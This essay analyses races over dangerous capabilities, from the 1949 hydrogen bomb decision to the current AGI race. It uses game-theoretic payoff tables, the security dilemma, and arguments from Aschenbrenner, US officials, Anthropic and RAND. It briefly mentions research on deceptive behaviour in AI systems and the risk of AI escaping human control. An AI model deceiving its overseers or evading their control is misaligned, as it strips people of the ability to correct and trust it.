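# Races in which each side fears lacking a dangerous capability more than having it

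## The comparison each actor makes and the games it can lead to

In an arms race, rivals build up weapons or other dangerous capabilities in response to one another. In some arms races, the builders would prefer that the capability did not exist. Each thinks it is dangerous to build and hold, but more dangerous to lack while a rival has it. American officials argued this way about the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and many people in governments and companies now argue this way about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all human mental work. If every actor able to build the capability reasons this way, they all build it, and they may all end up worse off than if none had. Scholars analyse such races with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and with ideas from international relations.

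### The hydrogen bomb, 1949

In the autumn of 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, the American government had to decide whether to develop a much more powerful weapon, then known as the "Super". The Atomic Energy Commission (1949), the civilian body in charge of the country's nuclear programme, told President Harry Truman that one Super would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. The commissioners knew of no peaceful use for it, but they thought the odds of success were better than even and that the Soviet Union could probably build one in about the same time.

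The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wanted to find out whether the hydrogen bomb would work. On 23 November they wrote to the Secretary of Defense that Soviet possession of the weapon without American possession "would be intolerable", and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, made a similar point in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*. He argued that if the United States alone renounced the bomb, the Soviet Union could very easily end up the only country with it.

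The Commission's scientific advisers had taken the opposite view three weeks before the Chiefs wrote. No member of the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, would endorse a high-priority programme. Six of the eight members present thought the dangers to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage, and wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge. The commissioners split three to two against going ahead at that time. Truman overruled them, announcing in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that work would continue until the world had a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy.

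### One rule, two comparisons

Each actor compares two harms. The risk of having is the harm it expects from building and holding the capability, including accidents that hurt everyone. The risk of lacking is the harm it expects if only a rival has the capability. The rule of thumb behind the race is to build the capability if the risk of lacking is larger.

Both are estimates, and they can change quickly. In its November memorandum, the Atomic Energy Commission warned that perhaps ten Supers might pollute the earth's atmosphere to a dangerous extent. By the time Strauss wrote his letter, newer studies had raised that figure to many hundreds. The higher figure greatly reduced the expected size of a shared disaster, a catastrophe that strikes all actors whoever caused it. This made building the Super look better, even without new information about the Soviet Union.

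However, the rule only tells an actor what to do if the rival builds, because lacking the capability is a risk only when a rival has it. If the rival does not build, the actor has to decide whether sole ownership, with all its dangers, is better than a world in which nobody has the capability. Someone can consistently want the bomb if the Soviets will have it and want no bomb at all if the Soviets will hold back.

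People who cite the race as a reason to build tend to treat these two comparisons as one. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives an unusually clear example from a 1903 British army memorandum, in which W. G. Nicholson considered three cases for a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off than before. Nicholson favoured the railway because even that was better than letting Russia build alone. He never considered the case in which neither side built, which by his own account would have left Britain in the same position without the expense. Jervis thought this omission strongly biased the analysis.

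The Joint Chiefs of Staff made the same omission in their memorandum. They called a Soviet monopoly intolerable and listed the military uses of an American bomb, but they did not consider a world in which neither side had one. The same confusion appears in a common slogan about AI, "If we don't build it, they will". The slogan is a forecast of what the rival will do, but people use it as if it also settled which outcome is best. It ignores the possibility that the rival's choice depends on one's own.

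Actors can consider the cases separately, as Truman's planners did in NSC 68, a 1950 strategy paper. They wrote that if the Soviet Union got the hydrogen bomb first, the free world would face more pressure or an attack. If the United States got it first, it would be able to put pressure on the Soviet Union for a time. They also judged that the effective elimination of atomic weapons from peacetime arsenals would be to America's long-term advantage.

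### Four outcomes

Call it racing when an actor develops the capability at full speed and gives up safety work to do so. Call it restraint when an actor does not build, pauses, or builds more slowly than it could. Two actors with two choices each can produce four outcomes, which game theorists usually label with the initials of "reward", "punishment", "temptation" and "sucker's payoff":

- R, both restrained. Neither actor runs the risks of a race, and neither gains an edge.
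- P, both racing. Each carries the risk of having, is exposed to the other's accidents as well as its own, and has no sure lead to show for it.
- T, racing alone. The actor carries the risk of having and gets whatever sole possession brings.
- S, restrained alone. The actor bears the risk of lacking, along with its share of any disaster the rival causes.

If the rival races, the actor does better by racing when P is better than S. If the rival is restrained, the actor does better by racing when T is better than R. An actor that does not know what the rival will do has to weigh these by the chance, p, that the rival races. It should race when

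p(P − S) + (1 − p)(T − R) > 0.

Most of the disagreement about whether a race is inevitable is disagreement about the signs of those two brackets.

### Five games

The tables below rank the outcomes for two actors, A and B, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). A's rank comes first in each cell.

If both brackets are positive, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game of this kind. In the version in Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), the authorities hold two prisoners but can convict them only on a minor charge. If both keep quiet, both get light sentences. If one informs on the other, the informer goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get moderate sentences. Each prisoner's payoffs are therefore ordered T > R > P > S.

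Table 1. Prisoner's dilemma

| | B restrained | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrained | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is restrained, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 1 from restraint and 2 from racing. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning that it is better than the alternative whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2, when both could have had 3 from restraint. Mutual racing is also the game's only equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. This assumes that the two play the game only once. If they expect to play it repeatedly, each also has to consider how the other will respond next time.

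The stag hunt differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that everyone's first choice is mutual cooperation, which makes the ordering R > T > P > S. Hunters surround a stag, and if all stay at their posts, all eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, that hunter eats a little, the stag escapes and the rest go hungry.

Table 2. Stag hunt

| | B restrained | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrained | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
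| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

No strategy is dominant now, because A's best choice depends on B's. The game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. An actor that switches to racing while the other restrains itself drops from 4 to 3, and one that switches to restraint while the other races drops from 2 to 1, so neither gains by switching alone. Both actors prefer mutual restraint, but the rankings don't guarantee that they will reach it. Jervis listed reasons why a hunter in the stag hunt might still doubt the others: they might not understand the situation, might be unable to resist a passing rabbit, or might themselves doubt a third hunter. A hunter who voices these doubts gives the others more reason to expect that he will abandon the hunt.

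How much doubt it takes to make an actor race depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. Suppose an actor values mutual restraint at 0, racing alone at −2, mutual racing at −5 and being restrained alone at −10. By the formula above, it should race once it thinks the rival is more than 2/7, or about 29%, likely to race. If the harm of being restrained alone grows from 10 to 30, the threshold falls to 2/27, or about 7%. The actor still likes mutual restraint best, but a small suspicion is enough to make it race. Jervis made the same point with the example of a hunter who will starve without food today and so is likely to take the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his colleagues.

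This is also why a description of people caught in a race is seldom enough to tell which game they are in. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes how two countries can get stuck in a position where neither can change its strategy without losing out, though both would benefit from changing together. That description fits both a prisoner's dilemma and the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt. To escape it in a stag hunt, each side needs to be confident that the other will hold back. That confidence doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because an actor sure of its rival's restraint still does best by racing.

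In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each driver's best result is to keep going while the other swerves, but a collision is the worst result for both, so the ordering is T > R > S > P.

Table 3. Chicken

| | B restrained | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrained | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

An actor ranks the outcomes like this if it expects one reckless project to be survivable but two at once to end in a shared disaster. The rule of thumb then fails in the very case where people usually apply it, because an actor whose rival is certain to race should hold back. There are again two equilibria, and in each, one side races and the other gives way. Jervis noted that each side then tries to convince the other that it won't give way, for instance by committing itself in advance or by pretending not to understand the danger.

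Oye adds two games that get less attention because their results are obvious. In one, deadlock, both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint (T > P > R > S).

Table 4. Deadlock

| | B restrained | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrained | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

In deadlock, racing is each side's dominant strategy, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but neither side regrets the result and there is no bargain to strike. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts that scholars explain with them. Oye concluded from this that an observer who sees a conflict should first suspect deadlock, before asking why two sides with a common interest failed to act on it.

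In harmony, restraint is the dominant strategy. One ordering that produces it is R > S > T > P.

Table 5. Harmony

| | B restrained | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrained | 4, 4 | 3, 2 |
| A races | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Oye defines harmony slightly differently, as a preference for showing restraint alone over racing alone, but the ordering in Table 5 meets both definitions. An actor could have this ordering if building the capability mostly endangered the builder and owning it gave little power over anyone else.

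Three of the other games differ from the prisoner's dilemma by one swap in how the outcomes are ranked. Swapping the best two outcomes gives a stag hunt, swapping the middle two gives deadlock, and swapping the worst two gives chicken. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, uses such swaps to show how people managing a shared resource could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and then into a game in which their interests fully agree. In a race over a dangerous capability, revising one estimate may be enough to change the game. If the expected shared disaster becomes bad enough, sole possession no longer looks better than mutual restraint, and a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. This is why researchers who model the AI race can agree on the method but disagree about which game describes the race.

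The Americans debating the hydrogen bomb in 1949 were already playing different games. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff called a Soviet monopoly intolerable, they implied that P is better than S. That ranking holds in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a deadlock, and their memorandum doesn't show which they had in mind because they never ranked a world without the bomb. Strauss and his fellow commissioner Gordon Dean wanted to try secret talks on international control and build the bomb if the talks failed, which rules out deadlock. In the General Advisory Committee, Fermi and Rabi come closest to the stag hunt, because they made restraint conditional on a Soviet pledge. The majority's position looks like harmony. They would have held back even if the Soviets might not, partly because they thought the existing stock of atomic bombs would serve about as well for reprisals. So the advocates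 and the majority disagreed less about Soviet plans than about how bad it would be to lack the bomb. Jervis reads the dispute the same way. He says opponents of a crash programme thought America's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought that in that event "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

### The security dilemma

In the tables, everyone can see each actor's ranking. Real governments have to guess their rivals' rankings, and much of their evidence is what the rivals build. Herz (1950) named the resulting problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Where groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry that the others will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure and drives them to prepare for the worst. Herz called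 the result a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation".

In Jervis's shorter definition, many of the means by which a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. This is common between countries but rare within one, where people can put bars on their windows without endangering their neighbors. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open. Before the First World War, its Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that this navy posed no risk to Germany comparable to the one a superior German fleet would pose to Britain, because no naval victory could bring the British any nearer to Berlin. But the Germans saw that the same navy could seize their colonies and trade in any dispute.

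Two actors can end up racing even when both have the stag hunt's ranking, in which mutual restraint is the best outcome. A builds the capability for protection. B cannot see A's reasons, so it raises its estimate of the chance that A means to race. Once that estimate passes the threshold at which racing is its better choice, B builds too, and A takes this as proof that it was right to start. This can happen even if both want only safety, but the example does not establish whether real rivals misread each other this badly.

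Jervis argued that the strength of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A line of forts can stop an army but can't be used to invade, and Russia's choice of a different railway gauge from its neighbours was defensive in the same way. A state that relies on such measures shows that it does not plan to attack, while a state that does plan to attack has to buy offensive weapons, which gives the others warning. When nobody can tell the difference, peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressive ones. If attack also has the advantage, Jervis calls the situation "doubly dangerous", and he thought Europe before 1914 came close to it. If defence has the advantage, the dilemma is weaker even when the weapons look alike, because an increase in one side's strength adds more to its own safety than it takes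 from the other's.

The hydrogen bomb was hard to classify as offensive or defensive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff listed it in consecutive lines as a possible deterrent to war and as an offensive weapon of the greatest known power. A Soviet planner watching the programme from outside could not have told which purpose lay behind it. Yet Jervis pointed out that once both sides can strike back with nuclear weapons after any attack, attacking makes no sense, and the effect is much the same as if defence had the advantage.

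### The premises of an inevitable race

The comparison alone does not make a race inevitable, because three of the five games have an equilibrium in which at least one side holds back. The argument for inevitability needs three further premises.

The argument assumes that all actors rank the outcomes alike and that each would rather race whatever the others do. If B has the ranking in Table 5, B stays out no matter what A does. If B has the stag hunt's ranking, B's choice depends on what it expects from A. When more actors could build the capability, the assumption has to hold for more of them.

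The argument also assumes that one actor's restraint does not lower the total danger, which was the last point in the memorandum by the Joint Chiefs of Staff. On this view, an actor that drops out passes the lead to someone else. The shared disaster stays just as likely, and the actor that dropped out now also bears the risk of lacking the capability. This assumption keeps S at the bottom of the ranking. If one actor's restraint made everyone much safer, S could rise above P, and Table 3 would then apply instead of Table 1.

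Finally, the players of a prisoner's dilemma cannot trust a bare promise of restraint. Both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, so both would sign a treaty if each could count on the other to keep it. But each would also gain by breaking it, so they need some way to detect or punish cheating. Fermi and Rabi, in their annex to the report of the General Advisory Committee, thought a pledge worth offering even without inspectors, because existing instruments would very probably detect another country's test. Jervis pointed out that even leaders who sincerely mean to keep an agreement cannot bind their successors to it, a problem that instruments cannot solve.

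## The case for getting the capability first

Many people who accept that a race is dangerous conclude that the right side has to win it. They argue that someone will build the capability whatever any one actor does, that whoever has it first will gain a large and lasting advantage, and that some possible holders are much worse than others. They also argue that an actor far enough ahead can slow down near the end and use the time to make the capability safe. If all this is true, being the only side to hold back (S) is by far the worst outcome, and racing with a comfortable lead is safer than a close race (P).

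### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this argument about AI in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicted that countries with superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in almost every field, would completely dominate countries without it. He argued that billions of automated scientists and engineers would fit a century of military progress into less than ten years, so a lead of one to three years in AI could become a lead of decades in weapons.

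Aschenbrenner's example of such a gap is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. But the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided bombs, better sensors and early stealth aircraft. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could even neutralize a rival's nuclear weapons, for instance by finding its submarines or by building thousands of interceptors for each missile.

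He most feared a dictator getting the capability first, because robot soldiers and police would never join a coup or a revolt, so a dictatorship might become permanent. He wrote that he trusted free societies to keep correcting their mistakes. His argument did not depend on Western values being superior, and he wrote that he did not know what the right values were.

Aschenbrenner called the idea of an AI safety treaty fanciful. Arms control in the 1980s left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built a few more would have gained little. But a country that cheated on an AI treaty would gain a decisive advantage if a lead of a few months is enough for one. He attributed the instability to both the temptation to break out and the fear that others will. The temptation makes the treaty a prisoner's dilemma, but the fear alone could wreck a treaty even in a stag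 hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does.

He proposed instead that democracies build up a lead and then "cash in" parts of it, perhaps by delaying six months at a critical moment to check that the AI was safe. He thought this would be possible with a lead of two years but not with one of two months. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer its rivals a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs if they accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

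Racing harder doesn't create such a lead if the rival speeds up too, and Aschenbrenner expected China to make an all-out effort. Much of his practical advice was therefore about keeping AI methods and chips from China. He wanted AI companies to tighten their security at once, because he thought China could easily steal their methods, and he praised the American controls on chip exports. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has likewise described the main task for America and its allies as not "squandering our advantage".

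A leader also can't use its whole lead for safety work, because it would then no longer be ahead. If a rival becomes dangerous once it is within six months of the leader, a leader that is two years ahead can spend eighteen months on safety, and one that is eight months ahead can spend two months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's advantage in computing power at about tenfold, and equates this to a lead of one or two years. That is at or below the lead Aschenbrenner considered healthy.

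His forecasts have had mixed results. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a retrospective, finds his predictions about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics. He had expected a security response, but export controls became looser, and research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems weakened the case for his optimism about safety. Both developments count against his plan, which needs a protected lead and a leader who can use it to make AI safe.

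### The American government and Anthropic

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It describes more ordinary stakes than Aschenbrenner does, saying that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The White House compared this to the space race, but winning that race did not enable the United States to stop the Soviet Union from flying its own missions.

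The plan includes research on controlling AI systems and monitoring for unforeseen risks. But its introduction treats regulation mainly as a barrier to innovation, and the plan does not propose, as Aschenbrenner does, that the leader should slow down when safety requires it.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who helps run the government's AI policy, has since compared the risks directly. In June 2026 he said that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us", ranking this above concerns over safety or jobs (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he went further and said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). Taken literally, this means that no risk of having the capability could justify falling behind.

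President Donald Trump told CNBC in July that AI needed some guardrails, "but you want to do as little as possible" (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). When a reporter asked him in September whether the industry should slow down, he said he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported that he also expected winning to help address the risks. This resembles Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to work on safety, but Trump did not specify which rules he might accept.

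Bessent has another reason for staying ahead. He thinks China is willing to talk about AI only because America leads, and he favours the talks. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes his plans in November for the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models, and an agreed channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

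Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI development to slow down but agrees with the government about who should lead it. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Unlike Bessent, he added that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had given two reasons for fearing a Chinese lead. The first was that Chinese projects would run risks of losing control of AI that American companies were carefully preventing. The second was that if they escaped those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The first reason concerns a shared disaster and the second abuse of power, and they call for different responses. Giving a careless rival better safety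 methods might help as much as beating it, but it would do nothing to stop a rival that plans to use the capability for conquest.

*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the system of government as a bigger problem than Chinese values in a future run by the Chinese Communist Party. It argues that even a fairly pleasant future under that system would miss much larger gains from continued moral progress. On accidents, it notes that most work on the risks of uncontrolled AI has come from the West, though some is emerging in China.

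### From a lead to lasting dominance

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) he calls the argument that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI in more of its factories, and a lead in models might vanish with the next release. Drones need minerals, factories and trained units as well as AI. Bauschard would count it as a serious advantage if, for example, China could attack American weapons and infrastructure through their software and America could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them.

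The Gulf War shows what a lead in deployed equipment can do, but not that a year or two's lead in AI models would produce that equipment lead. In 1991 the coalition had already manufactured its better weapons and trained its troops to use them. Aschenbrenner expected robot factories to turn a lead in models into a lead in equipment, but acknowledged that unknown frictions could slow things down.

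*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects other scholars' doubts about the advantage of getting the capability first. One is that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to make any lead short-lived. Aschenbrenner shared this worry, so by his own account the advantage lasts only if the leader's security is much better than when he wrote.

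One part of his argument has become stronger since 2024. Amodei reported in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If AI speeds up its own development, a small lead in models may widen. It is still unproven that this lead would become a lasting military advantage, and the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years.

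Supporters of racing don't need to be certain that a rival would gain permanent domination, because even a small chance of it is a very large expected harm. By the same reasoning, a small chance of losing control of AI is also a very large expected harm. Bauschard finds Amodei inconsistent about this risk, because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes that China's AI will obey the state. Building the capability gives no advantage if nobody can control it. Aschenbrenner would answer that a lead gives the leader time to learn how to control it, so the argument again depends on how long the lead is.

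### "If we don't, someone else will"

AI companies have used the same reasoning about one another. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and by the end of the year he and Musk had founded OpenAI with several colleagues. He planned a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

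Musk was especially afraid of DeepMind, the AI company that Google had bought in 2014. He wrote in February 2016 that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". OpenAI's founders wanted many people to have powerful AI, so that others of similar strength could keep any bad actor in check. Aschenbrenner later wanted a single alliance to be far ahead of everyone else. Both treated their idea of a safe outcome as a reason to build, although the two ideas were nearly opposite.

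Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic to make the risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. Musk also left OpenAI. Fortune (2023) reported that he had hoped it would be a counterweight to Google and that it disappointed him. He started xAI in 2023. Hagy (2023) wrote that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity, and that they were racing each other to build a superintelligence that would serve human interests.

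These founders combined two claims. The first is that abstaining changes nothing, because someone else will build the capability anyway. If true, this answers the charge that a new builder does harm, but it gives nobody a reason to join, since joining would change nothing either. The second is that taking part improves the outcome, which requires that the new builder can influence it.

In his email, Altman reconciles them by treating the arrival of AI as fixed and the identity of the first builder as open. This leaves out timing, since a new company might not affect whether AI arrives but still make it arrive sooner, with less time for safety work. The claim that abstaining changes nothing also does not carry over from individuals to groups. Each of five companies might be right that the other four would carry on without it, but all five could still stop together.

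People often make the same argument about countries. Opponents of American AI laws have said that if the United States slows down, China will jump ahead, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that this was "absolutely correct". Given the economic and military value of AI, he thought it was rational for both sides to keep going unless there was very strong evidence of danger.

### When every builder is the safer one

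A simple calculation shows what the second claim requires. Suppose that an existing builder has a risk r of causing a shared disaster. A new company would have a lower risk, s, and a chance q of getting there first, but the extra competition would add x to the risk of whoever wins. The new company lowers the total risk only if

q(r − s) > x.

With r at 20%, s at 10%, and an even chance of getting there first, the left side is 5 percentage points. If competition adds 3 points, the total risk falls from 20% to 18%. But if the founders are wrong and their company is no safer than the old one, the risk rises to 23%. The case for joining would look the same to them either way, because they rely on their own estimate of s.

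Anyone can make this estimate in their own favour. Musk did so against Google and later against the company he had helped to found. A Chinese developer who distrusts American companies can do the same and join the race, even if the estimate is wrong. Defenders of democratic leadership may reply that their claim is true and the other side's is false. If so, that is a good reason to prefer their victory, but it would not stop the other side from racing.

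The emails also contain some evidence about x. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI announced itself, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone there "massive counteroffers", and suggested raising pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The following February, Musk told his colleagues to pay whatever it took to hire the best people, and said that OpenAI needed a significant result within six to nine months. He also said it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. An actor following that rule will overestimate the chance that its rivals are racing, and so will race more readily itself. OpenAI was in a contest with DeepMind from its first day, though the emails don't show how much sooner AI arrived because of OpenAI.

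### The race to the top

Amodei replies that a careful company can make its rivals safer as well as itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* explains how what he calls a "race to the top" is supposed to work. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Good researchers prefer responsible employers, so competitors have to match Anthropic's practices to hire them. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so. Customers and the press can sometimes have a similar effect. He says that "race to the top" does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

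If Anthropic's example lowers its rivals' risk by y, the condition for joining becomes

q(r − s) + (1 − q)y > x.

In the earlier example, if competition added 3 points and y was 4 points, the total risk would fall from 18% to 16%. A company with no chance of finishing first could still do good, as long as y was greater than x. This makes the race to the top a better argument for joining than the hope of winning, and it doesn't depend on rivals being unable to improve.

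Amodei concedes that the strategy involves a "real tension". A leading company can pull others up with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Both effects therefore grow as the company moves ahead, and the argument does not establish which grows faster. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. His account of recruits and competitors is evidence that Anthropic does pull others up to some degree. But he heads the company whose existence that account justifies, and he offers no comparable estimate of how far Anthropic has sped up its rivals. Quartz made a related criticism of an earlier essay in which Amodei warned about the trillions of dollars at stake in AI. It said he was describing a gold rush that he was helping to lead, while presenting Anthropic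 as the only company worrying out loud.

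## The case that only an enforced rule can stop the race

Anthropic's strategy depends on its rivals choosing to follow its example. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, they will copy only what is easy and doesn't slow them down. On this view, every actor reasons correctly, yet they all end up worse off. Replacing the leaders wouldn't help, since the new ones would face the same payoffs. Stopping the race requires changing the payoffs for everyone at once, which takes a rule enforced with penalties.

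People often use the same premise to argue against slowing down at all. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the main objection as each state's incentive to break such a moratorium. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed out that shortly after the call, Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Critics conclude that a moratorium is unworkable, but supporters of an enforced rule see the same incentive as the reason it needs inspectors and penalties.

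*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the premise as a formula in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's. A country that pauses for safety work while its rival continues becomes less secure. But the formula has no term for a shared disaster, so it doesn't always produce a prisoner's dilemma. If two equal rivals speed up together and ψ is below 1, both become more secure by this measure, and the result is a deadlock game in which neither side would want a rule. A model would have to include the danger of a shared disaster to show that racing leaves both worse off in this case.

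### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon, researchers at the think tank RAND, count both. In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives up some safety work. The baseline is slower development, not a halt, and one of the two always gets AGI in the end. The model has four quantities:

- A is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first.
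- B is the smaller payoff to the other country.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still wins against an accelerating rival. It is below 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is the cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

A country's expected payoffs are then

R = 0.5A + 0.5B (both restrained)

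T = (1 − x)A + xB − c (accelerating alone)

P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c (both accelerating)

S = xA + (1 − x)B − c (restrained alone).

Subtracting gives the two comparisons that each country has to make:

T − R = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

P − S = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

P − S is always positive, so a country whose rival accelerates should accelerate too. If the rival is restrained, the answer depends on c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

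(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the first-mover advantage, A − B, multiplied by how much speeding up improves a country's chance of winning. If c is larger than this product, the game is a stag hunt. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16.

Table 6. Payoffs to each country when A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3

| | c = 10 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrained (R) | 60 | 60 |
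| Accelerating alone (T) | 66 | 51 |
| Both accelerating (P) | 50 | 35 |
| Restrained alone (S) | 34 | 19 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

When c is 10, a country gains 6 by accelerating against a restrained rival and 16 by accelerating against an accelerating one. When c is 25, it loses 9 by accelerating against a restrained rival but still gains 16 against an accelerating one. It should then accelerate only if it thinks the chance that its rival will accelerate is above 9/25, or 36%.

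The gain of 16 is the same in both columns because c drops out of P − S. Once the rival accelerates, both countries already suffer the shared harm c, and joining in does not add to it. This would be true even if c were 1,000. A government can therefore believe that the race is likely to end in catastrophe and still correctly conclude that it should speed up, if it is sure its rival will.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, found a similar "cancellation effect" in a model where two players decide when to launch AGI. A disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so its severity doesn't affect how eager each player is to go first, although it does affect whether the project is worth the risk. If the disaster is bad enough, there is a range of conditions, which Tan calls the "suicide region", where the players race even though they should expect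 a loss. In both models, the danger cancels out only when a player assumes that somebody will go ahead.

The RAND result also assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues list as an assumption that future work could change. Suppose the shared harm is 10 when one country accelerates but 30 when both do. P, the payoff when both accelerate, then falls to 30. This is below the 34 a country gets by holding back while the other accelerates, so the game becomes chicken.

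The figures in Table 6 also show how large a fine an enforced rule would need. Suppose that c is 10 and any country that accelerates pays a fine. A fine of more than 6 makes restraint the better choice if the rival also shows restraint, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A fine of more than 16 makes restraint better whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the fines have to be twice as large. Both countries should welcome such a rule, because each gets 60 instead of 50 and nobody pays a fine as long as the rule works. But if the rule binds only one country, that country gets 34 and its rival gets 66.

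### Choosing again and again

Real governments can change pace as they go. In the repeated version of the RAND model, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries choose again if it doesn't. If each round is a prisoner's dilemma and the countries know which round will be the last, repetition doesn't stop them from racing. Neither country has a reason to hold back in the last round, so neither has anything to lose by racing in the round before, and so on back to the first.

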